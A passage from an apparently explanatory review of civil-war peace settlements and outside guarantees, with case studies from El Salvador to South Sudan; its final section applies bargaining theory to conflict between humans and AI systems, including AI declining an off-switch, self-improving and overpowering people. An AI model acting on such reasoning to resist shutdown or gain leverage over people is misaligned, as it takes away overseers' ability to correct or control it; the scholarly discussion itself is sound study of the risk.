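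Suppose the winner of the election will control 80 of a prize worth 100, and the loser 20. Rebels who think they have a 20 percent chance of winning can expect 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 20 = 32, less than the 35 they can expect from war. A few cabinet posts before the election may not change their decision. If the constitution guarantees the loser 35 and leaves the winner 65, the rebels can expect 41 and prefer peace. With an even chance of winning, they would expect 50 under either rule, so the guarantee matters mainly to a side that expects to lose.

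To test the argument, Johnson collected data on 124 settlements signed between 1975 and 2015. Because some settlements included several rebel groups, she studied 168 pairs of a government and a rebel group. She counted a conflict as over if the fighting between a pair stopped within six months and did not resume for at least five years. This happened in 43 percent of cases.

The table shows the chances of success that her models predict. Each group of rows comes from a separate model, so figures should be compared only within a group. The two figures marked "about" are calculated from her coefficients.

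| Comparison | Terms of the settlement | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| National government | No power-sharing | 58% |
| | Temporary coalition | 22% |
| | Lasting constitutional guarantees | 94% |
| Army | No military terms | about 38% |
| | Rebel troops join the army | 29% |
| | Rebel troops join and rebel leaders share command | 82% |
| Centre and regions | Neither of the terms below | about 12% |
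| | Lasting share of central government or military command | 53% |
| | Power or resources devolved from the centre | 67% |
| | Both | 92% |

These results could explain why earlier studies reached different results. Temporary coalitions appeared in about 35 percent of the settlements and constitutional guarantees in about 18 percent. Grouping two temporary coalitions with one constitutional guarantee would give an average predicted success of 46 percent, fairly close to the 58 percent without power-sharing, because their opposite effects would largely cancel out. Combining troop integration with shared command would hide a similar difference. In Johnson's models, troop integration alone had no significant effect, which conflicts with the finding by DeRouen and colleagues.

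Burundi shows how a lasting guarantee can work. Its settlement gave the Tutsi minority a larger share of seats than its share of the population and required a two-thirds majority for important laws, so Tutsi politicians kept a veto whoever won the election. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, the 2003 settlement divided the presidency and four vice-presidencies among rival leaders only until the 2006 election. One former rebel movement won less than 5 percent of the vote, and its leaders backed a new rebellion to keep their influence in the east.

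Johnson therefore objects to temporary power-sharing, not to power-sharing in general. Her estimates are less certain than the rise from 58 to 94 percent suggests. Only about 22 settlements had lasting constitutional guarantees, and the 95 percent confidence interval for how much these multiplied the odds of success runs from about 4 to 58. The coding of individual cases also matters. Among 16 African settlements that she lists, all eight with constitutional terms succeeded and all eight temporary deals failed. One of the successes is Angola in 2002, which was closer to a government victory than to a negotiated settlement. The contrast remains striking without Angola, but the case shows that peace resulting from military defeat can be mistaken for the result of constitutional design.

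A government may also offer permanent terms only when it sincerely wants peace or knows it cannot win. Johnson looked for conditions that predicted each type of power-sharing, including the two sides' relative strength, and found no clear pattern. Selection is therefore less likely to explain the whole result, but she could not measure a government's sincerity.

Lasting guarantees may have drawbacks that a five-year test cannot detect. Johnson notes that permanent quotas can preserve wartime divisions and reward leaders who appeal only to their own group. She also points to later violence in Lebanon, Mali and Mozambique, which observers had once considered consolidated democracies.

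### Groups outside the settlement

A settlement can reassure its signatories but provoke others. If one rebel group receives cabinet posts, other groups may conclude that violence brings rewards, and commanders who receive nothing may form their own movements. In *Peace for our time?*, Ottmann (2020) studied this danger after 65 settlements signed between 1989 and 2006 in 29 African and Asian countries.

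Battle deaths between signatories fell from more than 1,200 in the first month after an agreement to about 200 a month five years later. Deaths in fighting with groups outside the agreement fell much less, from about 800 to 500. Studies that record only whether the signatories returned to war miss this second kind of violence.

Ottmann found that the number of deaths in fighting with outsiders varied with the type of power-sharing. Each government ministry held by rebels was associated with about 15 percent fewer deaths. At that rate, six ministries, the average in countries with such arrangements, would mean 62 percent fewer deaths. Terms that spread power more widely were associated with more violence, with deaths more than doubling for each additional arrangement for regional autonomy, parliamentary quotas or proportional representation.

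He attributes the difference to who controls the state's resources. Former rebels in the cabinet can use ministries to pay their commanders and reward their supporters, which makes it harder for excluded leaders to recruit. Autonomy and proportional elections give signatories less control of state money and create openings for rivals. In the Philippines, for example, the autonomous region was too weak for the rebel movement that had signed the agreement to control its territory, and a competing movement grew.

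This finding may be compatible with Johnson's, that lasting guarantees work better than cabinet posts, because the two studies measured different outcomes. Lasting guarantees may persuade the signatories to disarm and also make it easier for other groups to organise. A government that includes every armed leader in the cabinet may suppress outsiders effectively but give those leaders a reason to leave before the next election.

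The association may also arise because countries with several armed regional movements are more likely to adopt autonomy and would have more fighting anyway. Ottmann accounted for the number of excluded rebel groups, but a count does not measure how strong or angry they were. His data have the advantage of recording power-sharing in practice, month by month, so a promised ministry that the rebels never received does not count.

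### Whether governments share power where war is likely

Governments, like guarantors, may favour hard or easy cases. A simple comparison will understate the benefit of power-sharing if governments share power mainly with groups that were likely to rebel anyway, and exaggerate it if they share power mainly with groups that were unlikely to rebel.

Wucherpfennig, in *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War*, includes both possibilities in one model. A government may want to win over a threatening group, but it may also fear that the group will use its new position to seize power. The government decides whether to share, and the group then decides whether to fight. If the government offers a share x of a prize worth 1, and the group values the promise at only a fraction Ω of its face value, the group accepts when

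Ωx ≥ p − c.

Here p is the group's chance of winning a war and c is its cost of fighting. In the worked example, p is 0.5 and c is 0.15, so the right side is 0.35. An offer of half the prize is acceptable only if Ω is at least 0.7. Power-sharing may therefore still need outside support. Wucherpfennig cites peacekeepers, along with legislatures and political parties, as institutions that can make the promise more credible.

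He then built a statistical model that follows the same sequence of decisions and applied it to ethnic groups around the world. Governments did share power strategically, in anticipation of conflict. Even after allowing for this, he found that power-sharing reduced civil conflict and concluded that critics had overstated the case against it.

This is a useful reply to the claim that power-sharing causes the wars that follow it. But the result depends on how well the model describes the decisions of governments and groups, because he had no outside event that assigned power-sharing for unrelated reasons. He also studied ethnic representation in national governments, including those of countries that had never had a civil war. A cabinet seat in a peaceful state carries less risk than one that a rebel leader receives for giving up his army, so the finding may not apply fully to peace settlements.

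### South Sudan, 2018–2026

South Sudan became independent in 2011, and a UN peacekeeping mission has been there since. War broke out in December 2013 between forces loyal to President Salva Kiir and those of his former deputy, Riek Machar. Maina reports in *South Sudan postpones first national elections until February* that the war killed at least 400,000 people. A 2015 power-sharing agreement collapsed the following year, when the two forces fought in the capital, Juba.

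Kiir and Machar tried again to share power in South Sudan in September 2018. Under the new agreement, Kiir remained president, Machar became first vice-president, one of five vice-presidents, and Machar's movement received 9 of 35 ministries. The parties also promised to form a single army and hold elections in 2022. They formed the unity government in 2020 but carried out few of the other terms.

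Kiir could weaken the arrangement without formally ending it. In 2023 he dismissed the defence minister, who belonged to Machar's movement, and gave the ministry to his own party. The commission monitoring the agreement condemned the decision. Daily Maverick's *Arrest, prosecution of Riek Machar signals crisis for South Sudan's fragile peace* (2025) notes that the 2018 agreement had dropped safeguards on decision-making that were in the 2015 agreement, and describes the attempt to reform the security forces as bungled.

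In March 2025, after an attack on an army garrison at Nasir in the north-east, the authorities put Machar under house arrest. That September they charged him with treason, murder and crimes against humanity, which he denies. The Intergovernmental Authority on Development (IGAD), a bloc of East African states and one of the agreement's guarantors, warned of a return to violent conflict. But Uganda, an IGAD member, sent troops to support the government's army, as allAfrica's *Race Against Time to Stabilise South Sudan As Elections Loom* reports. By January 2026, ceasefire monitors had recorded a 43 percent rise in hostilities involving the signatories.

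In May 2026 a senior American official called South Sudan's 2018 peace agreement flawed but said it was the basis of the government's legitimacy. He said it was "farcical" to claim that the parties were holding a dialogue while Machar was on trial (Africanews, *US official urges South Sudan authorities to uphold 2018 peace agreement*, 2026). Kiir went further despite this protest.

On 22 September 2026 Kiir dissolved the unity government and the national legislature, and removed Machar and the four other vice-presidents. Xinhua's *South Sudan president dissolves transitional gov't ahead of December elections* (2026) reports that parliament had amended the election law a day earlier so that he could stay in office until the vote. Kiir insisted that the peace agreement had not collapsed. Yasmin Sooka, who chairs the UN Commission on Human Rights in South Sudan, disagreed, and in October she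 warned of a "constitutional coup".

On 14 November the election commission moved South Sudan's first national elections from 22 December to 11 February 2027. Four days earlier, the head of the UN mission had told the Security Council that elections could not replace political dialogue or the implementation of the agreement, according to ABC News' *South Sudan postpones first national elections again, to February 2027* (2026). By then Kiir was governing through a caretaker administration, and Machar was still on trial.

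The settlement resembles the temporary coalitions in Johnson's data, because the parties' shares of government were due to end with an election. Her theory predicts that rebels will leave before they lose their power to fight, but here the president dismantled the arrangement after his rival had grown weaker. In terms of the worked example, the value of an attack rose from 60 back towards 80 as Machar's movement split and lost the defence ministry. An expected punishment of 10 would no longer have been enough to deter an attack, and the guarantor's warnings gave Kiir little reason to expect even that much.

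The UN mission did not prevent Kiir from removing Machar, but South Sudan is a poor test of outside enforcement. The mission's mandate was to protect civilians and support the agreement, not to keep Machar in office or punish Kiir. The case does show that counting a country as having peacekeepers can be misleading when nobody has promised to defend the terms that matter most to the weaker side.

The agreement still had some value. Violence decreased after 2018, and the two main armies did not return to large-scale fighting with each other until early 2025. A researcher using Walter's five-year test could therefore count the settlement as a success, even though its central bargain later collapsed.

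## Settlements that held without an armed enforcer

Researchers cannot tell from the statistics how much of a UN mission's effect comes from force. They can, however, study individual settlements to see whether peace can survive disarmament when no outsider is ready to fight for it. A single clear case would show that armed enforcement is not always necessary, though enforcement could still make peace more likely to last.

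### Colombia 1958 and Yemen 1970

Walter counts only two civil wars between 1940 and 1990 that ended in a lasting settlement without an outside guarantee. In Colombia, the Liberal and Conservative parties agreed to divide political offices equally and take turns holding the presidency. In Yemen, the republican government gave posts to its royalist opponents, though not to the royal family.

Walter argues that these exceptions, Colombia and Yemen, tend to confirm her rule, because they were also the only two wars in which neither side could launch a surprise attack. Small bands of armed peasants did most of the fighting in Colombia, and the national army largely stayed out. Yemen's royalists had no regular army and had to bargain with tribal sheikhs for men before each large operation. Once the leaders had agreed on terms, they could buy the loyalty of the generals or the tribes. They had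 no armies of their own to disband, so they never went through the dangerous period that a guarantee is meant to cover.

This follows from her theory, which concerns the risk of giving up an army. But she identified the missing armies after she knew how the wars had ended, which makes her evidence look stronger than it is. Without Colombia and Yemen, 13 wars with a signed treaty remain. The settlements succeeded in all 6 wars with a guarantee and failed in all 7 without one. Excluding the two cases lowers the probability of so large a gap arising by chance from 0.6 percent to 0.06 percent without adding any new observations.

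The seven settlements that failed were in Greece, China, Jordan, Vietnam, Laos, Chad and Uganda. Most of the combatants there clearly had organised forces, so Walter does not seem to have applied her rule about organised armies only where it helped her argument.

Both exceptions have other explanations, though. Walter acknowledges in a footnote that Colombia's rigid division of power made each party feel safer. In 1967, Egypt withdrew the troops it had sent to fight for Yemen's republicans, and Saudi Arabia then stopped paying for the royalists' war. Colombia's settlement is also a doubtful success, since armed bands kept killing people there well into the 1960s.

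Even with Walter's explanation, her theory could be refuted by a case in which two sides with real armies made peace, at least one of them disarmed, and the settlement lasted without a guarantor. The greater danger is that the theory becomes harder to test as the definition of "guarantee" broadens, which happened between her 1997 article and her 2002 book. A peace that held with a few hundred observers supports the theory if verification alone counts as a guarantee, but contradicts it if only a promise to use force counts.

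### Reform instead of force in Central America

Peceny and Stanley (2001), in *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America*, argue that outsiders can end civil wars without offering to use force. Their evidence comes from Nicaragua, El Salvador and Guatemala, where wars ended in the 1990s. El Salvador and Guatemala had no forceful guarantees, yet they were more stable afterwards than Nicaragua, which had the strongest security guarantees of the three.

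Venezuelan paratroopers backed the UN observers in Nicaragua, where the Contra rebels disarmed in 1990. Within about a year, some of the rebels had taken up arms again, as had some former government soldiers. Guatemala's 1996 settlement had only about 150 UN military observers, who stayed for a few months.

Peceny and Stanley attribute the successes to the promotion of liberal democracy. They argue that international pressure and new political opportunities led the combatants to adopt democratic norms and institutions, which changed their goals as well as what they could achieve. If they are right, a former rebel who has become a party politician complies without having to be deterred, because he no longer sees war as an option.

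Three countries are too few to show that guarantees are unhelpful. Nicaragua may have received troops because its settlement looked shakier, and Guatemala's rebels were so weak by 1996 that they had little military protection to lose. It is also hard to distinguish a leader who believes in democracy from one who expects to gain money or office from it. GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, summarises a study that found a cycle of social exclusion, crime and weak government in post-war Central America, rather than a self-enforcing cycle of peace, democracy and development. This finding is a serious criticism of liberal reform as a programme, but the old armies did not go back to war.

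Walter also describes how generous terms were not enough to settle Nigeria's civil war. The government offered the Igbo people an amnesty, a fair share of federal jobs and mostly Igbo police in their own areas, but the Igbo still feared persecution and the two sides never reached a settlement. Promised reforms therefore need something to make them believable. El Salvador is the best case for finding out what that might be, because both sides there had real armies.

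### El Salvador, 1992–94

The war between El Salvador's government and the FMLN, a coalition of left-wing guerrilla groups, lasted about 12 years. In November 1989 the rebels launched an offensive in the capital. According to Montgomery, in *Getting to Peace in El Salvador*, the offensive exposed the army's incompetence but also showed that the FMLN could not set off a popular uprising. Both sides returned to negotiations, with the UN as mediator.

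The FMLN had long insisted on joining the national army. In September 1991 it dropped this demand in exchange for a role in a new civilian police force and in a national commission overseeing the accords. The rebels would instead disband completely, and the government would halve its army, dismiss officers who had abused human rights and dissolve the old security forces. The final agreement, signed at Chapultepec Castle in Mexico City on 16 January 1992, also promised land to former fighters.

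The UN mission, ONUSAL, opened in July 1991, six months before the ceasefire, and began investigating human rights abuses that October. According to the United Nations history of the mission, the Security Council authorised 380 military observers and 631 police observers for the ceasefire, but the police contingent never reached full strength. The ceasefire rules that the mission supervised, reproduced in Peace Accords Matrix's *Chapultepec Peace Agreement*, allowed rebel forces and army units stationed near them to leave their assigned positions only with ONUSAL's consent and for a few listed purposes. The mission's soldiers were there to observe, and there were fewer of them than the 500 Walter required for a moderate guarantee.

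The FMLN was to demobilize in fifths while the government carried out matching reforms. Peace Accords Matrix's *Demobilization* shows how often each side paused to pressure the other. When two of the old security forces failed to leave their barracks on time, the rebels refused to finish gathering at their camps. The first fifth demobilized on 30 June 1992 and the second on 24 September. Six days later the FMLN halted the process because the government was late transferring land. The army then suspended its own cuts. UN officials negotiated a new final deadline of 15 December, and both sides resumed.

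The observers doubted the FMLN's weapons lists from the start. Peace Accords Matrix's *Disarmament* reports that the observers refused to accept the first delivery as a full fifth of the arsenal, and that the weapons the FMLN handed over in August were in poor condition. By December the observers were satisfied. The FMLN became a legal political party on 14 December, and the next day the UN declared the armed conflict over.

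On 23 May 1993, an explosion in Managua, the capital of Nicaragua, revealed a hidden weapons store belonging to the FMLN, the Salvadoran rebel group. It was one of 114 stores inside and outside El Salvador that together held tons of weapons, including anti-aircraft missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Says Salvadoran Rebels Have Given Up Their Weapons*. Salvador Sánchez Cerén, who led one of the FMLN's factions, told the UN secretary-general that the rebels deeply distrusted the army. In a letter quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1993), he said they had kept the weapons as "a last bargaining chip".

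President Alfredo Cristiani threatened to cancel the FMLN's status as a political party. The Security Council advised against it, warning that this could severely damage the peace process. The FMLN instead had to disclose and destroy all its weapons. It missed the first deadline, but ONUSAL verified the destruction of the last weapons on 18 August 1993.

The episode supports Walter's view that disarming frightens rebels even when they have accepted the political terms. It also changes the value of El Salvador as evidence, because the FMLN was not defenceless in front of an unreformed army, although the official timetable implied that it was. By the time the FMLN gave up its real reserve of weapons, the army had finished its reductions, nine months ahead of schedule, and Cristiani had completed the dismissal of abusive officers. The hidden weapons could not deter an attack, because the government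 did not know about them, but they would have made an attack less deadly to the rebels.

From August 1993 the FMLN was disarmed, and no foreign force had promised to defend it. Late that year, gunmen killed three senior FMLN officials within a month. The government joined the FMLN in condemning the death squads, and the peace survived. In 1994 the governing party won the presidential run-off with 68 percent of the vote, and the FMLN accepted defeat. FMLN candidates later won the presidency in 2009 and, with Sánchez Cerén, in 2014.

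Several pressures took the place of an armed guarantor. Neither side had much hope of winning the war, and the government depended on the United States, whose Congress had voted in 1990 to halve military aid. As long as it had concessions left to make, each side could also suspend them until the other caught up. Montgomery reports that the two sides never violated the ceasefire during the ten and a half months of demobilization. Land reform went much worse, and in March 1995 more than half of those entitled to land were still waiting for their titles.

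El Salvador is therefore a counterexample to the claim in Walter's 1997 article, but only a partial one to her theory. It shows that two organised armies can end a war with observers supervising. They did so by weakening the government's army before the rebels were fully exposed, partly through a breach that the observers had missed.

### Aceh, Nepal and Colombia

Aceh, on the Indonesian island of Sumatra, is a harder test because the rebels disarmed while the government's army remained far stronger. The Free Aceh Movement (GAM) had fought for independence since 1976. In December 2004 a tsunami killed about 170,000 people in the province. The two sides signed an agreement in Helsinki on 15 August 2005, after talks led by former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari.

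The European Union, Norway, Switzerland and five South-East Asian countries sent a little over 200 unarmed monitors. GAM had to surrender 840 weapons in four stages between September and December 2005. After each stage, Indonesia withdrew some of the soldiers and police it had brought in from outside the province, and more than 31,000 left in all. GAM met its target in December and dissolved its armed wing. Indonesia could still keep 14,700 soldiers and 9,100 police in Aceh.

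Walter expected this kind of staged disarmament to fail, since GAM must at some point have become unable to defend itself. The monitors left in December 2006 and the peace has lasted. GAM had strong reasons to comply, because in return for giving up its demand for independence it received self-government, local political parties and 70 percent of the revenue from the province's oil and gas. A former GAM member won the election for governor just before the monitors left. Indonesia's government wanted foreign reconstruction aid, and an attack would have badly damaged its reputation.

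An earlier agreement, in December 2002, also brought foreign observers to Aceh, but it collapsed within six months and the army launched a new offensive. The parties had put off the question of independence in 2002, whereas the 2005 agreement settled the political dispute. By 2005 GAM had also suffered two more years of war, and the tsunami had changed both sides' priorities. Any of these differences could explain why the second attempt succeeded.

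Nepal's governing parties and Maoist rebels signed a peace accord in November 2006, after a ten-year war that had killed more than 13,000 people. The rebels did not have to give up their weapons at the start. They moved into camps and locked about 3,500 weapons in containers, but kept the keys. The national army locked up a similar number and largely stayed in its barracks. The Security Council authorised up to 186 unarmed monitors, who watched the weapons stores day and night with cameras and alarms.

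A party that broke the agreement could have rearmed quickly, but not secretly. For more than five years, neither side had to give up its ability to return to war. When the UN mission left in January 2011, thousands of Maoist fighters were still in the camps, and the army took control of the camps and their weapons only in April 2012. By then the Maoists had won the most seats in the 2008 election and led a government, and the monarchy had been abolished. About 1,400 of their fighters joined the army, and most of the others took cash.

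Verification in Nepal was also badly flawed. UN monitors accepted 19,602 people as Maoist combatants. In a video that became public in 2009, the Maoist leader Prachanda told his followers that the movement had inflated its numbers and really had about 7,000 to 8,000 fighters. The deception caused a scandal, but the war did not resume. Nepal shows that unarmed monitors can oversee two armies for years. It is weaker evidence on whether they can protect a side that has disarmed, because the Maoists disarmed only after becoming one of the country's main governing parties.

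Colombia's agreement with the FARC, its largest guerrilla group, required more of the rebels than of the government, which, unlike El Salvador's, did not have to halve its army. The parties signed a revised text in November 2016, after voters had narrowly rejected the first one. About 7,000 fighters gathered in 26 zones. Unarmed UN observers worked in joint teams with government and FARC representatives, and by September 2017 the UN had collected 8,994 weapons, including some from hidden stores that the FARC had disclosed.

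The rebels' main protection was legal and political. Former fighters who told the truth about their crimes before a special court could avoid ordinary prison, and those who went back to war risked losing this benefit. The agreement also guaranteed the FARC's new party ten seats in Congress for two terms, which ran until 2026. Matanock and Lichtenheld studied conditional incentives of this kind. They give individual leaders a strong personal reason to comply, because a commander who rearms gives up his own freedom as well as his party's seats.

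The fear of disarming proved justified for many people. By early 2024 the UN had counted more than 400 murders of former FARC members since the agreement. Other armed groups committed many of these killings, often in areas the FARC had left and the state had not occupied. Some commanders never joined the peace process, and the FARC's former chief negotiator, Iván Márquez, announced a return to arms in August 2019. But most former members stayed out of the war.

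Implementation has been slow. The University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute monitors the agreement's 578 commitments. By late 2023 the parties had completed about a third of them, and roughly half had barely begun or not begun. The FARC had handed over its weapons within a year of signing, while rural reform was due to take 15 years. Once the rebels had disarmed, they could no longer halt their own compliance to press the government to move faster, as the FMLN had done over land.

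Colombia is evidence that a large rebel army can disarm without an armed guarantor and that most of its members will keep the peace. It is weaker evidence that such a settlement brings peace to the whole country, since fighting continued with dissident factions and with groups that had never signed. UCDP counts each pair of opponents separately, so a researcher following its rules could record both a lasting settlement and an active conflict.

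### The PKK's disarmament since 2025

The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) began its armed campaign against the Turkish state in 1984, and the conflict has killed about 40,000 people. In February 2025 its imprisoned founder, Abdullah Öcalan, called on the organisation to disarm and dissolve. The PKK declared a ceasefire in March and announced its dissolution on 12 May.

On 11 July 2025, 30 PKK fighters burned their weapons at a ceremony near Sulaymaniyah in northern Iraq. Turkish and Iraqi Kurdish officials were involved, but no international mission supervised the process. In August the Turkish parliament set up a commission to discuss legal changes. On 26 October the PKK said it was withdrawing its remaining fighters from Turkey to northern Iraq, where most of its forces already were.

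The two sides did not sign a public agreement on political and military terms, so this is not yet a settlement in the sense used for the other cases. They also began without agreeing on the order of steps. Turkey wanted to confirm disarmament before changing the law, while the PKK wanted legal protection for returning fighters and political reforms before it gave up more weapons. The ceremony barely reduced the PKK's strength, since it had several thousand fighters. Walter argued that such gestures are weak evidence of a side's intentions when they are small enough to be safe.

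The PKK's bases in Iraq gave it some protection without a guarantor, and Öcalan's authority over his followers made a split less likely. But neither can reassure a fighter who wants to go home to Turkey without facing prison. If the rest of the organisation disarms relying on domestic law alone, that will be strong evidence against the need for an outside guarantee. If it doesn't fully disarm, the cause could be fear, a dispute over Kurdish rights or events in neighbouring Syria, and researchers would again struggle to tell which.

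### When outside pressure weakens peace

Some scholars go further than Peceny and Stanley and argue that outsiders can make peace less durable. In *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005), Werner and Yuen studied ceasefires in wars between states and found that peace was more likely to fail when third parties had pressed the belligerents to stop fighting. They reason that war reveals which side is stronger. If outsiders interrupt it too early, the terms may not match what each side believes it could win, and one side will want to renegotiate by force.

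Suppose a government expects to gain 60 by fighting on and 50 by signing an equal split. If its foreign patron threatens to withdraw aid worth 15 unless it signs, fighting is worth only 45, so the government signs. When the patron loses interest, fighting is worth 60 again and the government has reason to break the treaty, even if the rebels have kept every promise.

In *Agreement without Peace?*, Beardsley (2008) found a similar pattern in international crises, where mediation made peace more likely in the short run but more fragile in the long run. A mediator's money, threats and information can make a deal attractive for a while, but these fade when the mediator leaves. Beardsley was most concerned about mediators that use heavy leverage.

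Both studies concern relations between states, where the parties keep their armies. After a civil war the danger is greatest in the first months or years, so even temporary pressure could help the parties through that period. El Salvador's government signed under pressure from the UN, the United States and four other countries, and the peace held. But the agreement also changed the army and the police while the pressure lasted, and those changes remained afterwards.

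Toft (2010), in *Ending Civil Wars*, questions the preference for negotiated settlements. She found that civil wars from 1940 to 2002 were less likely to recur after a victory than after a negotiated settlement, and that rebel victories were especially stable. She argues that a winner has an army strong enough to punish anyone who returns to war, while settlements usually promise benefits for cooperation without creating a comparable threat. She therefore recommends that negotiators pay much more attention to security-sector reform, which means rebuilding the army, police and other forces so that they can keep order and obey a civilian government.

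Her advice fits El Salvador well, but that does not mean outsiders should let wars run until one side wins. Many thousands of people may die in the years before a victory, and the wars that one side can win may differ from those that end in negotiation.

Later research also casts doubt on whether settlements are less durable than victories. Thorsten Gromes of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF) examined 48 civil wars that ended between 1990 and 2009 for his 2025 book *Sustaining Peace After Civil War*. He reports in PRIF's *How Can Sustainable Peace Be Achieved?* that peace agreements were at least as effective as victories at preventing another war. Ceasefires that left the political dispute open did worse. Grouping such ceasefires with full agreements makes negotiated endings look more fragile than they are. Caplan and Hoeffler did group them, which may partly explain why they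 found a much higher risk of renewed war after settlements than after victories.

Gromes also tested an idea close to Werner and Yuen's, that peace lasts when the division of political benefits matches the military balance. He found a connection, but it was weaker than he had expected. Ceasefires tended to have larger mismatches than victories or agreements. They also attracted fewer peacekeepers and less civilian help, partly because outsiders had less confidence in them. How well ceasefires hold therefore reflects the kinds of conflict that produce them as well as their lack of political terms.

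His findings on force give mixed support to both sides of this debate. Peacekeepers succeeded where conditions were favourable, but in the most difficult group of cases peace failed every time despite their presence. When former rebels still had the means to start another war, such as separate forces or territory, the risk of war was higher, but peace often survived if the settlement had addressed their political concerns.

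The 48 cases include both agreements and other endings, so the number in each group is small. Gromes recorded whether war had resumed by 2012, so he observed the latest cases for only about three years. His result is good reason to reject a general rule that victories are safer, but it is not enough to establish that agreements are safer. It also does not show that negotiators can do without guarantees, because many of the agreements had peacekeepers.

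### What the agreement contains

If political terms help to hold a settlement together, researchers need to measure those terms. *A Substantive Approach to Peace*, published in the European Journal of International Relations in June 2025, notes that earlier work on the durability of settlements emphasised how the parties negotiated, and turns instead to the issues that rebel groups fight over. The distinction matters in Aceh, where monitors were present in both 2002 and 2005 but only the second agreement settled the question of independence.

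Kumek, Duran and Çiçek (2026), in *Pathways for Overcoming Commitment Problems in the Transition from Intrastate Conflict*, compare 34 comprehensive agreements signed between 1989 and 2012. They look for combinations of features that regularly accompany peace, rather than estimating the separate effect of each feature. They score each agreement from 0 to 1 on how clearly it has each of five features: power-sharing, transitional justice (such as amnesties, truth commissions and reparations), reform of the state, international assistance and implementation. They judge success by the number of years of conflict in the 15 years after signing, using UCDP's threshold of 25 deaths.

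No single condition, including international assistance, was necessary for peace. South Africa's 1993 agreement scored only 0.05 for assistance, yet the peace lasted. The table gives the scores for some of the agreements.

| Agreement | Power-sharing | Justice | Reform | Assistance | Implementation | Lasting peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Salvador 1992 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
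| Aceh 2005 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Nepal 2006 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| South Africa 1993 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Mozambique 1992 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Cambodia 1991 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Angola 1994 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

Kumek and colleagues identify five combinations that they regard as sufficient for peace. El Salvador and Aceh fit two of them, which combine power-sharing and high implementation with either broad reform or strong assistance. Nepal and Guatemala fit a third, which combines reform and assistance without extensive power-sharing. The last two are limited power-sharing with limited justice provisions, and little justice, reform or assistance. It is hard to see how the absence of these features could keep the peace, and some of these conflicts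 may have been easier to settle.

Of the 34 agreements, 25 fit at least one combination, and 17 of those led to lasting peace. The nine that fit no combination all failed. The combinations match the outcomes fairly well, but Kumek and colleagues derived them from the same 34 agreements, so the match does not show how well the combinations would predict a new case. Kumek and colleagues do not claim to have established causes.

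Implementation is the hardest condition to interpret. The agreements in Mozambique and Cambodia scored the same on content, but Mozambique carried out much more of its agreement and, unlike Cambodia, stayed at peace. However, the implementation data cover the ten years after signing. Parties that return to fighting stop carrying out the terms, so a low implementation score can be a result of war as well as a cause.

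The scores also depend on what the parties wrote in the main agreement. Nepal received 0.05 for power-sharing, although the Maoists took about a quarter of the seats in an interim parliament two months after the accord and joined the government soon afterwards. The measure of assistance combines monitoring, peacekeeping and other help, so it does not distinguish an armed force from a team of inspectors. The study is useful evidence that settlements can last in several ways, but it cannot show which settlements would have failed without troops.

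Parties also need a way to change the terms when they fall behind. Kartsonaki, Fontana and Wolff examined 147 agreements from ten peace processes that had each relapsed into violence at least once. They identify three ways of keeping the parties talking: standing forums, regular reviews of implementation, and procedures for resolving disputes. Because all ten processes relapsed, the comparison cannot show that these arrangements prevent a return to war, and they argue instead that the arrangements limit the damage. In El Salvador, however, the UN and the two parties revised the timetable three times in 1992. Without those revisions, a missed deadline for land transfers could have become a reason to stop disarming for good.

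## How AI commitment mechanisms compare with outside guarantees

Civil war enemies turn to a guarantor because neither side can bind itself to keep the peace. Researchers who study conflict involving artificial intelligence have asked whether AI systems would need one too. Unlike a rebel leader's intentions, an AI system is a program that its operators can publish, copy, lock or combine with another. Most of this work is theoretical. Some proposals would replace the guarantor, while others would need one in a new form.

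### Why the same theory applies

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) starts from Fearon's bargaining theory of war. He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can anticipate an opponent's moves, and have roughly human-level power. He suggests that a war with them could be a civil war, with people and AI systems sharing a country like two ethnic groups.

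One danger he sees is that humans and AI systems would disagree about who would win a war between them. Nobody can convert an AI system's test scores into its chance of victory, there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and people who see AI systems as mere tools may assume that humans cannot lose to them.

Goldstein also expects AI systems to keep getting stronger. More data and computing power improve them fairly steadily, some abilities appear suddenly, and systems may learn to improve themselves. People would then have little reason to trust a bargain made today, and might attack before the balance of power shifted further. Goldstein regards sudden gains as especially dangerous, which fits Fearon's model, where states avoid war as long as each shift in power is small. However, his evidence for sudden gains comes from test scores, which he himself argues are a poor guide to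 military strength.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) also applies the theory to conflicts between AI systems. Clifton thinks machines may differ from people in how credibly they can commit, whether they can change themselves or build successors, and how well they can model each other. One of his examples develops Powell's point about indivisible prizes. Two countries that trust the same war simulator could let it decide who gets a disputed territory instead of fighting a war. The loser would still have to accept the result, so a simulator can settle a disagreement about strength but not a commitment problem.

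*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to large numbers of AI agents that act for different people and companies. It too cites Fearon, and names uncertainty about the other side and the inability to commit to peace as two major causes of costly conflict.

The theory transfers easily to AI because it requires only two sides, human or not, that want the same resources, a fight that would destroy some of those resources, and nobody who can enforce a deal. But it is of little use when one side is vastly stronger. Goldstein sets such cases aside and compares them to people stepping on ant-hills. If an AI system were certain to win a war that destroyed only 1 of a prize worth 100, it could expect 99 from fighting. A bargain would still be possible, but it would leave people with at most 1.

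### What corresponds to disarmament

Goldstein discusses two bargains that would themselves shift power. People may want AI systems to accept an off-switch, and AI systems may want permission to improve themselves. He points out that a system that accepts an off-switch agrees to become less powerful. That puts it in much the same position as rebels who have disarmed, although this comparison is an inference from his argument.

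People can also be the side that disarms. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) traces human influence over AI to the resources people supply, such as labour and chips, and the penalties they can impose. By this reasoning, people disarm when they hand over the chip factories, power stations or computer networks they would need in a dispute.

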